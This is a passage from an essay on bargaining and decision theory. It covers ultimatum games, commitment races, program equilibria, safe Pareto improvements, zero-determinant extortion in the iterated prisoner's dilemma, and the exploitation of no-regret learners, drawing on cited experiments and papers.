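The weakness of this defence is that greed costs the proposer almost nothing. If even a small fraction of responders accept whatever they are offered, a proposer who can't tell them apart does better by demanding $8 from everyone. With one such responder in ten, he averages about 0.1 × $8 + 0.9 × $5 = $5.30. Responders can allow for this by rejecting greedy demands more often. *Ultimatum Game* considers responders who accept a $7 demand 70% of the time, which gives the proposer an average of $4.90. The demand is then profitable only if more than one responder in 14 is a "dove" who accepts it 90% of the time.

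People reject low offers more often than either rule would. *Ultimatum Game* quotes experimental figures in which responders accepted an even split 96% of the time, $4 only 79% of the time, and $2 only 27% of the time. A proposer who demanded $8 would have averaged $2.16. When the experimenter didn't allow offers above $2, people accepted $2 far more often. This suggests that they were responding to the proposer's choice and not only to the unequal result, though it doesn't show that they were reasoning about decision theory.

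Randomising also gets complicated when a rejection isn't final. Suppose a proposer demands $9 of $10, knowing that the responder will accept about half the time, and offers an even split whenever she rejects it. He averages $7 and she averages $3. Samin suggests always rejecting the opening offers and randomising only over a clearly final offer. But people sometimes improve an offer because they have learned something new, and a responder who can't tell this from a bargaining tactic will either be exploited or miss good deals.

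One could object that a responder who rejects $2 in order to get $5 is making a threat herself. A comment in *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum* agrees that this is a threat but says that threats can be good. It also imagines a proposer living among people who accept anything from $2 up. She plans to offer $2, as most others do, but then learns that this responder randomly rejects anything below $5. The commenter doesn't think decision theory yet settles what the proposer should do. The responder can use Yudkowsky's rule to defend a fair share, but she needs some other way to decide what is fair.

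### Commitment races

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can dare or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs, with the first driver's listed first:

| | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| First driver dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| First driver swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

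If one driver throws her steering wheel out of the window in view of the other driver, she gets 5, because the other is better off swerving. If both throw out their wheels before seeing what the other has done, both get −9. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences are drawn into races to commit first. He calls them "bullies" because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats. Whoever commits first therefore controls the other.

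The race to commit depends on which agent fixes its policy before taking the other's into account, not on which does so first in real time. An agent that thinks for longer may work out what the other has committed to, and then has to adapt to that commitment. So it has a reason to commit early, when it knows less about what it is committing to.

Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for a fair split. Years later they meet and are locked into a war, although neither intended to exploit anyone. He responds to the objection that people seldom end up in such fights by arguing that an AI system could bind itself just by changing its code, which is much harder for a person.

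Making a commitment revocable may fail to protect an agent from a clash. Suppose an agent demands 60% of a resource unless it finds that the other agent has demanded 60% too. If the other agent sees that the first will back down from a clash, it can profit by creating one, according to an April 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems.

### Whether updatelessness or fairness would end the race

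Anthony DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, doesn't think that being updateless removes an agent's incentive to commit early. The argument for waiting is that an updateless agent can always do later what a wiser version of her past self would have committed to. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent careless commitments, such as those of an agent who overlooked an acceptable compromise.

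An updateless agent ignores information that would weaken her bargaining position, and in Chicken this includes the news that the other driver has dared. If both drivers ignore it, they are choosing simultaneously. If the other driver dares with probability q, daring is worth 5 − 14q and swerving is worth 3 − 2q, so a driver dares if she thinks q is below 1/6. If two updateless drivers each start out 90% sure that the other will swerve, both dare and they crash. Nothing guarantees that their priors will be compatible. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* adds that no rule can tell an agent, independently of her beliefs, when to let her policy depend on the other agent's.

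DiGiovanni also criticizes the "Fair Policy" of committing to a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. He thinks it would solve the problem only under one of two assumptions, and he finds neither plausible.

One assumption is that nearly every agent who matters will adopt the same policy. If they have to commit before communicating, they would need to share a whole decision procedure. Even two followers of functional decision theory might model the situation differently, notice different evidence or approximate the ideal calculation in different ways. We also can't expect all agents to find the most effective way to bargain, because that depends on whom they bargain with. Agents who developed among different opponents may have learned different methods.

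The other assumption is that the opponent will look at the policy and choose the best response to it. But the fair agent refuses to adapt to unfair demands because adapting would make her exploitable, and the opponent may refuse to adapt to her for the same reason.

DiGiovanni makes a related objection to another of Yudkowsky's ideas, in which two sides who disagree make a series of counteroffers, each worse for the side making it and slightly worse for the other, until their offers meet. Neither side gains by starting with a larger demand. But an aggressive agent who expects its opponent to back down may not want to take part, because the opponent has less reason to limit its demands once fighting is ruled out. The opponent could promise not to ask for more if the aggressive agent takes part, but to make that promise credible, it would have to prove what it would have demanded otherwise.

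The best reply in the comments is that a fair agent doesn't need an opponent who reasons as it does. The opponent may have read the fair agent's source code and seen that it will reject a high demand, or may know from experience that most agents accept only roughly fair splits. DiGiovanni answers that the same reasoning works for an agent committed to a high demand, since its opponents can also read its code and see that it won't back down. Samin argues that sensible agents don't reward anyone for becoming an agent that won't adapt, so nobody has a reason to become one. A commenter on his post objects that the threatener and the target face the same choice between adapting and not adapting. The commenter thinks targets might gain an advantage by supporting one another, but that other asymmetries could favour threateners.

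DiGiovanni seems to be right that a policy can deter only opponents who take it into account before fixing their demands. That leaves open how often agents would dare. He doesn't expect aggressive demands to be normal, because a wider range of agents will accept fair ones. With the payoffs above, daring is a mistake for any agent who thinks the other has more than a one in six chance of daring. Crashes should raise that estimate if they are common enough for agents to learn from them, but agents can't learn this way in a single encounter with very high stakes.

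### Agents that read each other's code

Agents who can read each other's code have a way to reach mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where the obstacle is the incentive to defect rather than disagreement over how to divide the gains. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe a "program game" in which Alice and Bob each submit a computer program that reads the other's program and then cooperates or defects. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0.

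Suppose Bob submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If Alice submits the same program, her payoff is 3. If she submits any other program, Bob's program defects and she gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a "program equilibrium". This equilibrium is fragile because two such programs that differ only in a comment or a variable name will defect against each other.

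Other researchers have written programs that cooperate if they can prove that their opponent will cooperate. A simpler program cooperates 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. When two copies of this program meet, each simulates the other simulating it, but each level has a 1% chance of ending the chain, so it stops after about 100 levels on average. The last program cooperates and all the others copy it. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player $3, mutual defection pays each $1, and defecting against a cooperator pays $4. A program that always defects against this one then gets an average of 0.01 × $4 + 0.99 × $1 = $1.03, less than the $3 it would get by always cooperating.

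CDT agents can do all this. As DiGiovanni points out, the programs interact causally when they read each other. Alice chooses her program before Bob's reads it, so her choice affects what his will do, and CDT recommends the program that gets her 3. She defects only if she has no way to make her action conditional, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Conitzer and Oesterheld also note that program games take the designers' point of view, and leave open how an agent that is already running should reason.

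Being able to read each other's code doesn't settle which agent gets the larger share. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two people's AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, Slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and Slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, both people get nothing.

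Each person might expect the other to submit a flexible program, which requests its owner's favourite slot but gives way if the other program never will. The best response is to submit an inflexible program. If both people reason this way, they both submit inflexible programs and no meeting takes place, even though each program can read the other perfectly.

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose that each program first work out what would happen if both followed their original instructions. If the result would be wasteful and both programs specify the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise, they follow their original instructions. Here the programs could replace any clash with Slot 3, so that each person gets 1 instead of 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player prefers a program that will fall back at least as far as the worst payoff she could get from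 any efficient outcome, which is 1 in this game.

However, the fallback makes stubbornness less risky. A stubborn program now gets 3 if the other gives way and 1 if it doesn't, while a program that gives way to a stubborn one gets 1. If two players both submit stubborn programs, they get 1 each, whereas Slot 1 or Slot 2 would have given them a total of 4. The proof also assumes that players don't expect others to punish a willingness to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk is still studying how far that assumption can be trusted, and says that one of the published algorithms needs reworking because it makes its fallback offer unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

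### Making conflict less costly

Renegotiation of this kind is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as before, however they would have bargained. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair or on who would have won. For example, two countries about to fight over territory could instead accept a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning it as the war would have.

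The idea grew out of surrogate goals, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann first described publicly in 2017, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. An agent adopts an extra goal that doesn't otherwise matter, hoping that others will threaten that goal instead of what it really values. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an owner who makes their AI agent care about preventing people from burning money. A blackmailer can then threaten to burn some money instead of threatening to hurt the owner. If bargaining fails, the money burns and the owner is unharmed.

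The agent has to give in to the new threats as often as it would have given in to the old ones. If it gave in less often, the blackmailer would go back to threatening the owner, and if it gave in more often, the agent would be easier to exploit. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that one side may not know how attractive the other finds each kind of threat, which makes this hard to get right.

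Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how two drivers in Chicken could make a crash less costly without changing who swerves. In their version, the second driver also has an option called Concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never choose it, since swerving always pays more. Before playing, the two agree to write down "dare" or "swerve" and to let the result determine what they really do:

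| What they write | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs under the agreement | How they bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays 4 |

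Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the drivers' incentives are unchanged. If the other driver dares with probability q, daring is now worth 5 − 7q and swerving 4 − q, so a driver still dares only if she thinks q is below 1/6. If they play the written game as they would have played the real one, neither can be worse off, even if each is sure that the other would have swerved. But two drivers who are both sure of winning would never agree to a coin toss.

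If the drivers have no option like Concede, they can sell a bet on their own behaviour. They promise to pay an outsider 24 if both write "dare". If that happens, they both swerve and pay him what they saved by not crashing. If the outsider thinks each driver will write "dare" one time in six, he should pay up to 24 × 1/36 = 2/3 for the promise, and the drivers share the money.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested such agreements on 50,000 random games of each of seven sizes. Letting the players pay each other made these improvements larger and available much more often. But it also tended to put the players' interests in greater conflict over which improvement to choose. If each player insists on the one she likes best, they face the original bargaining problem again.

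Agents might also demand more because they expect the agreement to protect them, just as insured drivers may take less care. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks that others will accept such an agreement only from an agent whose demands stay the same whether or not those others take part. It expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but isn't overwhelmingly confident, because a hasty commitment by an AI system or its developers could rule them out.

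### Which dispositions each opponent punishes

None of these agreements makes a particular way of bargaining safe against everyone. Leaving them aside, each kind of opponent is hard on different dispositions:

| Opponent | Disposition that loses | Disposition that does better |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer who foresees the answer and acts on it | Giving in | Refusing, or paying rarely enough to make the demand unprofitable |
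| Blackmailer who can't foresee the answer or ignores it | Refusing | Paying, if the demand is smaller than the harm |
| Lender who would repossess anyway | Refusing | Paying |
| Proposer who foresees the responder's answer | Accepting any offer | Rejecting unfair offers often enough |
| Responder who rejects unfair offers at random | Demanding more than she thinks fair | Offering her a fair share |
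| Driver who has already committed to dare | Daring | Swerving |
| Driver who will swerve if the other commits | Swerving | Daring |
| Program that cooperates only with cooperators | Always defecting | Cooperating conditionally |

The best policy therefore depends on the mix of opponents, as it did with Yudkowsky and Soares's fallible blackmailer. Given the blackmail game's payoffs, an updateless agent pays if more than one blackmailer in ten sends the demand to everyone and the rest leave refusers alone. A CDT agent who could commit in time would do the same.

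## Extortion in repeated games and against agents that learn

In a repeated game, an exploiter can fix her strategy and wait for her victim to learn his best response to it, so she doesn't have to predict what he will do. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found such strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The more a victim raises his own score against one of them, the more the exploiter earns.

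In their standard version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Call the amount by which a player's average payoff exceeds 1 her surplus. The extortioner wants her surplus to be a fixed multiple of her opponent's. She remembers only the last round, and cooperates with a probability that depends on what happened in it. For a multiple of 3, one set of probabilities that works is this:

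| Last round | Her surplus | His surplus | Hers minus 3 × his | Probability that she cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only she cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only he cooperated | 4 | −1 | +7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Neither cooperated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To set her probability of cooperating, she starts from 1 if she has just cooperated and from 0 if she has just defected, then adds 1/26 of the figure in the fourth column. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives an elementary proof that this rule makes her average surplus three times his, however he plays. Each round changes her probability of cooperating by 1/26 of the fourth-column figure on average. Over many rounds these changes must average zero, because a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The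 fourth column therefore averages zero too, which gives the three-to-one ratio.

Suppose he always cooperates. If she cooperates in a fraction a of the rounds, then in the long run

a = 11/13 × a + 7/26 × (1 − a)

which gives a = 7/11. She averages 7/11 × 3 + 4/11 × 5 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and he averages 7/11 × 3 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Their surpluses are 2.73 and 0.91.

He has no better response. If he always defects, they get 1 each, and if he tosses a fair coin every round, he gets about 1.52 and she gets 2.56. Press and Dyson prove that remembering more of the game than she does won't help him either. They also simulated an extortioner with a multiple of 5 against an opponent who makes small changes to his strategy whenever they raise his score. He ended up giving her the maximum of 3.94 and getting 1.59 himself, however easily he could change each part of his strategy. As the multiple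 grows, her best possible score approaches 4.33, but his approaches 1, which leaves him almost no reason to cooperate.

Cooperating earns this victim 0.91 more per round than defecting would, so unlike the box seller's customer, he isn't voluntarily accepting a loss. He is worse off only compared with a player who could have got the extortioner to play fairly, and nothing in his experience suggests to him that this is possible.

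### What happens to extortioners in a population

An extortioner does badly against another extortioner. If each player's surplus has to be three times the other's, both surpluses must be zero, so each player gets 1. As extortion spreads, extortioners meet each other more often and their advantage disappears.

Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations in which players copy more successful players and occasionally try a different strategy. Cooperating lowered a player's payoff by 1 and raised the other player's by 3. Extortioners competed with unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, tit-for-tat players (who copy the opponent's last move) and "win-stay, lose-shift" or Pavlov players (who cooperate after any round in which both players made the same move). Extortioners were never the most common type, but they helped cooperation get started. In a population of unconditional defectors,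 an extortioner earns the same as everyone else, so extortioners can spread by chance. Once defectors became rare, win-stay, lose-shift players replaced the extortioners.

In further simulations, new players could adopt any strategy based only on the previous round, and each simulation tested ten million of these strategies. Selection favoured extortion only in populations of about ten or fewer. In a group this small, a player can outcompete the others by lowering their scores, even if her own score is poor.

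Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, show how a strategy can win every match and still die out. Their example comes from the same mathematical family as extortion, the "zero-determinant" strategies, but it fixes the opponent's score at 2 instead of fixing a ratio. The payoffs against Pavlov are:

| | Against a score-setter | Against Pavlov |
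|---|---|---|
| Score-setter earns | 2 | 2.45 |
| Pavlov earns | 2 | 3 |

The score-setter beats Pavlov 2.45 to 2 whenever they meet. But Pavlov players earn 3 from each other, so Pavlov players do better on average in any mixed population. In simulations with 1,024 players, Pavlov took over even when score-setters began as 60% of the population.

Extortioners could escape this problem by recognising each other and cooperating among themselves. Adami and Hintze calculate that score-setters who can do this displace unconditional defectors if they make up more than 20% of the population. If the defectors also learn to recognise and cooperate with their own kind, the score-setters need more than 69%. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) compared 164 strategies and trained new ones to do well in evolving populations.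 Some of the trained strategies developed "handshakes", opening moves that identify their own kind, and these strategies were the best at resisting invaders.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that selection favours generous strategies, which are close to the reverse of extortion. A generous player cooperates fully with anyone who cooperates fully with her. If the other player holds back, both earn less than they would from mutual cooperation, and the generous player earns the least. Although she never outscores her opponent, generous strategies took over in simulated populations of 100 that started with extortioners.

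Her generosity must have a limit. When selection is weak, a generous strategy of this family resists every rival in a population of 100 only if the other player's shortfall is at least about 51% of her own. If she punishes defection less than that, selection can favour a rival that replaces her. When Stewart and Plotkin allowed all strategies with a memory of one round, populations spent over 100 times longer near these robust generous strategies than chance predicts. This is strong evidence that selection favours them, but they make up a small part of all the possible strategies, so populations weren't necessarily generous most of the time.

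Which strategy wins also depends on the competitors. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that performed well across diverse settings.

Extortion does much better when the extortioners and their victims belong to separate populations, because extortioners then never play each other. Hilbe and colleagues modelled 80 hosts, each with 25 symbionts. When both species evolved at the same rate, everyone ended up defecting. When the symbionts evolved 500 times faster, they did better at first, but the hosts eventually became extortioners and took more than 90% of the surplus.

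The symbionts lost because they adapted quickly. Each did best by cooperating with its host, and none lasted long enough to outwait a host. This is the opposite of the usual expectation that an agent that corrects its mistakes faster will be harder to exploit. The same could happen between a company with a fixed pricing policy and customers who each look for the best deal it allows.

### People who refuse to be extorted

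Human players often give up money to avoid being extorted. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 German students each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, two extortionate and two generous. All four programs gave students a financial reason to cooperate fully. The students didn't know how long the game would last or what they were playing against.

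The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents, as the theory guarantees, but they earned only €0.192 and €0.208 per round, while the generous programs earned €0.235 and €0.237. Students cooperated 34.2% of the time with extortionate programs and 67.7% of the time with generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generous programs.

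Against the stronger extortioner, a student who cooperated 10% less lost 1.1 cents per round and cost the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the reduced cooperation as punishment for unfairness, and more than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had influenced their choices. The programs' strategies were fixed, so punishment could not make them fairer, but the students didn't know that.

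Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether people would give in to extortion if they knew they were playing a computer and had longer to learn. They divided 256 students among eight treatments and used the strong extortionate and generous programs from the German experiment. Some students played 60 rounds and others 500, and only some knew that their opponent was a computer.

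When students played 500 rounds against an opponent they knew was a computer, the extortionate program averaged 2.943 per round and the generous one 2.263. Students facing the extortionate program cooperated 56% of the time in the first 100 rounds and 76% in the last 100. In the final 60 rounds, that program averaged 3.127, more than it could have earned from constant mutual cooperation. Extortion earned more than generosity only when the game was long and students knew they faced a computer. Over 500 rounds against an opponent of unknown type, the generous program earned more, and over 60 rounds against a known computer, the two programs earned about the same.

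These results fit a distinction that Press and Dyson draw. A player with a "theory of mind" about the extortioner thinks that she might change her strategy in response to his. He is then playing an ultimatum game, in which refusing her terms might bring a better offer. If her strategy is fixed, refusing only costs him money. People may therefore have punished extortioners they thought were human and accommodated those they knew were machines. Wang and colleagues also suggest that people demand less fairness from machines, and their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

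Whether extortion succeeds between human players depends on the extortioner's other options. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had the power to have a partner replaced. Those who used it to extort earned 27.1 cents per round and their partners earned 16.1 cents, while those who didn't use it to extort earned 22.1 cents. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that people try to extort, but succeed only where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. Otherwise, their attempts made cooperation break down.

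Punishment doesn't reliably make extortioners cooperate either. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes players who competed for a €10 bonus. When they extorted their partners, the partners often defected in response, but this didn't make them more cooperative. Without the bonus, the extortioners would have earned less than generous players did.

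### Learners that can be led

A player who learns move by move, instead of adjusting a whole strategy, has different weaknesses. One common measure of how well he learns is his regret. Suppose that in round t his opponent plays a(t), he plays b(t), and his payoff is u(a(t), b(t)). After all the rounds,

Regret = max over b of Σ u(a(t), b) − Σ u(a(t), b(t))

A learner's regret is how much more he would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, given the moves the opponent actually made. He is a "no-regret" learner if his average regret per round tends to zero as the game gets longer. Many standard algorithms are no-regret, but some of them leave the learner open to exploitation by an opponent who plans ahead.

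Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, give a game between a learner and an "optimizer" who knows how he learns. With the optimizer's payoff first, and 0.1 standing in for a small positive number in their version, the payoffs are:

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
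| Optimizer plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. If she announced a fixed strategy and he best-responded, she couldn't profit from this, because he plays Mid if she plays Bottom more than half the time, and Right isn't profitable for her if she plays Bottom less than that. The most she can get by announcing a strategy, called her Stackelberg value, is 0 in this game.

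Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the learner always chooses the action that would have earned the most so far. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the other 500. The totals he goes by are:

| Action | After 500 rounds | After 550 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 50 | 0 | −450 |
| Mid | −500 | −450 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner plays Left until about round 550, then Right until the end. The optimizer earns nothing in the first phase and 2 × 450 = 900 in the second. During the second phase, the learner could have earned 1 per round from Mid, but he avoids it because it did badly in the first half of the game. His total is 0, and since playing any single action throughout would not have earned more, his regret is zero.

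Swap regret is stricter and would reveal his mistake. It measures how much he could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another, possibly with a different replacement for each action. If he had played Mid whenever he played Right, he would have earned 450 more, so his swap regret is 450.

Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer can't average more than her Stackelberg value against a learner whose average swap regret tends to zero. Over the rounds where such a learner plays Right, for instance, Right must be close to his best response to her average play, so she does no better in those rounds than if she had announced that average play in advance. A known method turns any no-regret algorithm into one whose average swap regret tends to zero. Ordinary no-regret learning also limits the optimizer to her Stackelberg value if the learner has only two actions or the game is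 zero-sum.

The optimizer doesn't need to read the learner's source code, because her plan works against any learner who mostly plays whichever move has the best record. Several popular algorithms do this. Deng and colleagues built on work by Braverman and colleagues, who showed that a seller facing this kind of buyer can earn more than the best single auction would bring. Finding the most profitable plan can be very hard, and *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) both study that difficulty. The difficulty protects learners only from the best plan, however, and playing one move for 500 rounds and then another takes almost no computation.

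Low swap regret doesn't guarantee a fair share. In the game of Chicken described earlier, a driver who always dares gets 5 and the other gets 1 once he has learned to swerve. Her Stackelberg value is 5, so low swap regret allows this outcome. Under mild assumptions, an optimizer can get arbitrarily close to her Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, because he learns from her behaviour and so lets her commit first.

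### What regret leaves out

Regret is calculated as if the opponent's moves were fixed, although the learner's own moves may have influenced them. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 1 or 2 more than cooperating in any round. A learner who chooses between the two moves can therefore have low regret only if he defects almost every time, even against someone who would have returned his cooperation. An extortioner gains no advantage over him, but they both end up with 1 per round, when he could have had 1.91 by cooperating.

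Conitzer and Oesterheld cite several experiments in which standard learning algorithms settled on mutual defection in repeated games. They also give an example in which two AI systems with almost identical goals do badly without anyone exploiting them. Each chooses the quality of its part of a service, from 0 to 7. Both receive the lower of the two qualities, and the one that chose lower gets a bonus of 4, which they split if they tie. If both choose 7, they get 9 each, but either could get 10 by choosing 6 instead. Typical learners keep undercutting each other until both choose 0 and get 2 each.

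Regret, like CDT, holds the box seller's predictions fixed when comparing choices. At least one of her boxes must be full in half or more of the rounds, so by this measure, always buying that box would have gained at least 50 cents per round on average. A customer who walks away every time therefore has high regret, although he made the right choice. Standard algorithms achieve low regret by choosing at random so that the opponent can't foresee their choices, which is impossible if the seller can predict the outcome of the randomization.

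In a repeated game, a CDT agent takes into account that defecting today may cause the other player to defect tomorrow. A learner that minimises regret over single moves ignores this effect, so its comparison of moves is cruder than CDT's.

### Steering what the opponent learns

An extortioner keeps her strategy fixed while her opponent learns. In opponent shaping, a player learns too, and changes her strategy partly to influence how her opponent changes his.

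Let x and y stand for the two players' strategies and V1 and V2 for their average payoffs. An ordinary learner changes x in whatever direction raises V1(x, y). A shaping learner expects her opponent to take a step towards a higher payoff of his own, and tries to raise

V1(x, y + η × ∂V2/∂y)

where η is the size of his steps. The direction of his step depends on x, so she may gain from a change that costs her something now.

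For example, suppose he cooperates with probability y in each round. She cooperates with probability k if he cooperated in the last round, and otherwise defects. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the averages are

V1 = 1 + 4y − ky − ky²

V2 = 1 − y + 4ky − ky²

For any fixed y above zero, she earns more by lowering k, because returning his cooperation costs her money, so an ordinary learner lowers it. Once k falls below 1/4, he earns more by cooperating less, and they move towards mutual defection. A shaping learner takes into account that a higher k makes him increase y. If both k and y start at 1/2, the gain from that increase outweighs the immediate cost when η is above about 0.1, so she raises k.

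Conitzer and Oesterheld cite Foerster and colleagues (2018) and Letcher and colleagues (2019) as early attempts to build learners that reach better outcomes than mutual defection. Foerster and colleagues reported that two learners that anticipated each other's updates could learn tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

A shaper can use the same ability to exploit an ordinary learner. Press and Dyson point out that a player can set her opponent's average score anywhere between 1 and 3, whatever he does. By slowly varying that score, she could reward him for any pattern she chooses in his last 1,000 moves, and he would learn to produce it. If both players try this, each has a reason to stop adapting before the other does, much as in a commitment race.

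### A new decision theory or a better model of the opponent

Deng and colleagues' learner could avoid his losses without changing his decision theory. He misjudged the optimizer because he gave her first 500 moves as much weight as her latest ones. If he had responded only to her previous move, he would have earned about 550 over the 1,000 rounds, and she would have lost about 1,000 by following her plan. But a learner who looks only at the last move is also easy to mislead. She could make him lose 1 in every round by alternating between Top and Bottom, although in this game she would lose too. Keeping swap regret low protects him more generally.

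An extorted player also needs to know whether the extortioner might change her strategy. Suppose they will play 500 rounds. Refusing to cooperate for the first 100 lowers his total payoff by about 91. If she then agrees to cooperate fully for the remaining 400, he finishes with 1,300, about 345 more than if he had accepted her terms throughout. If she doesn't, he can start cooperating again, and his loss is limited to the 91. Refusing is therefore worth trying if he thinks there is more than about a 21% chance that it will change her mind. CDT recommends this, as EDT and FDT do, because his refusal would cause her to change.

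If her strategy is fixed and doesn't depend on predicting his, he should cooperate under all these theories and accept a payoff of 1.91. The students who kept punishing a program had the wrong model of their opponent. Refusing to cooperate might have been right against a person, but against the program it was unprofitable whatever decision theory they used.

The theories can disagree if the extortioner chose her multiple before the game by predicting how the other player would respond. A CDT agent who enters the game after she has fixed her strategy cannot influence it, so he cooperates. If she foresees this, she will choose a multiple that leaves him little more than 1 per round. An updateless agent would refuse such terms, as would a CDT agent who committed to refusing before she made her prediction, so she would have a reason to offer them better terms. But if her strategy came from evolution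 or from dealing with other people, she never took their policy into account, and with a multiple of 3, refusing lowers their payoff by up to 0.91 per round. These agents therefore still need to work out whether she chose her multiple by predicting their response.

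## Whether losing to exploiters selects for a decision theory

An extorted player can often stop losing by learning more about his opponent. The box seller's customer and the homeowner who pays for letters about termites are in a worse position, because their losses come from the way they decide. It is natural to expect such losses to correct a bad decision theory, or to remove the agents who follow it. That expectation rests on four premises:

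1. Exploiters exist, and they can tell how an agent is disposed to act.
2. They take enough for the loss to matter.
3. Agents who lose to them are less likely to survive, to leave copies or to keep the same rule.
4. The cheapest way to stop losing is to adopt a better decision theory.

If only the last premise fails, exploitation will still change what agents do, but it won't settle which theory they follow.

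### Whether anyone would take the trouble

Philosophers have examined a similar argument about preferences. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. The agent starts with an apple and pays a penny for each swap it likes, so after three swaps it has its apple back and is three pennies poorer. Some writers on AI have argued that developers will work so hard to make advanced systems competent that those systems won't be exploitable in this way. Bales (2023) rejects that argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*. He sets aside the dispute between CDT and EDT, so his points apply to decision theories only where the cases are alike.

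An exploitable preference harms an agent only if somebody exploits it. That person has to know about the preference, want to profit from it and have the means. If the preference concerns a rare mineral, for example, the exploiter needs access to the mineral. Most exploitation doesn't rely on inconsistent preferences. Fraudsters lie, investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with, and states threaten to use force. These methods also work on agents with perfectly consistent preferences, so an agent that removes its inconsistencies may just lead exploiters to use them instead.

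The box seller needs less than Bales's exploiter does, because she deals only in money and makes a profit if her predictions are slightly better than chance. But a customer who learns to refuse her boxes can still lose his savings to a false prospectus, and that loss may be far larger. Bales notes that some forms of exploitation might be easier for an adversary who has an AI system's source code, but he doesn't explore this possibility.

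In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni doubts that agents often face problems where CDT and its rivals disagree. Nate Soares has argued that such problems are everywhere, because people leak information about how they make decisions and others act on it. For example, an untrustworthy person's face may show that she is untrustworthy before she has done anything wrong. DiGiovanni answers with the tickle defence, which says that an agent who already knows her own inclinations learns little more about them from how she acts.

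Suppose, for example, that half the people in a group are trustworthy. They keep their promises 90% of the time, and the others do so 30% of the time. Judging by faces alone, strangers trust 80% of the trustworthy people and 20% of the others. Across the whole group, strangers then trust 65% of the people who keep their promises and 27.5% of those who break them. But a woman who knows that she is trustworthy has an 80% chance of having been trusted whether she keeps her promise or not. She would learn nothing new about how strangers saw her by breaking it, so EDT gives her no more reason to keep it than CDT does.

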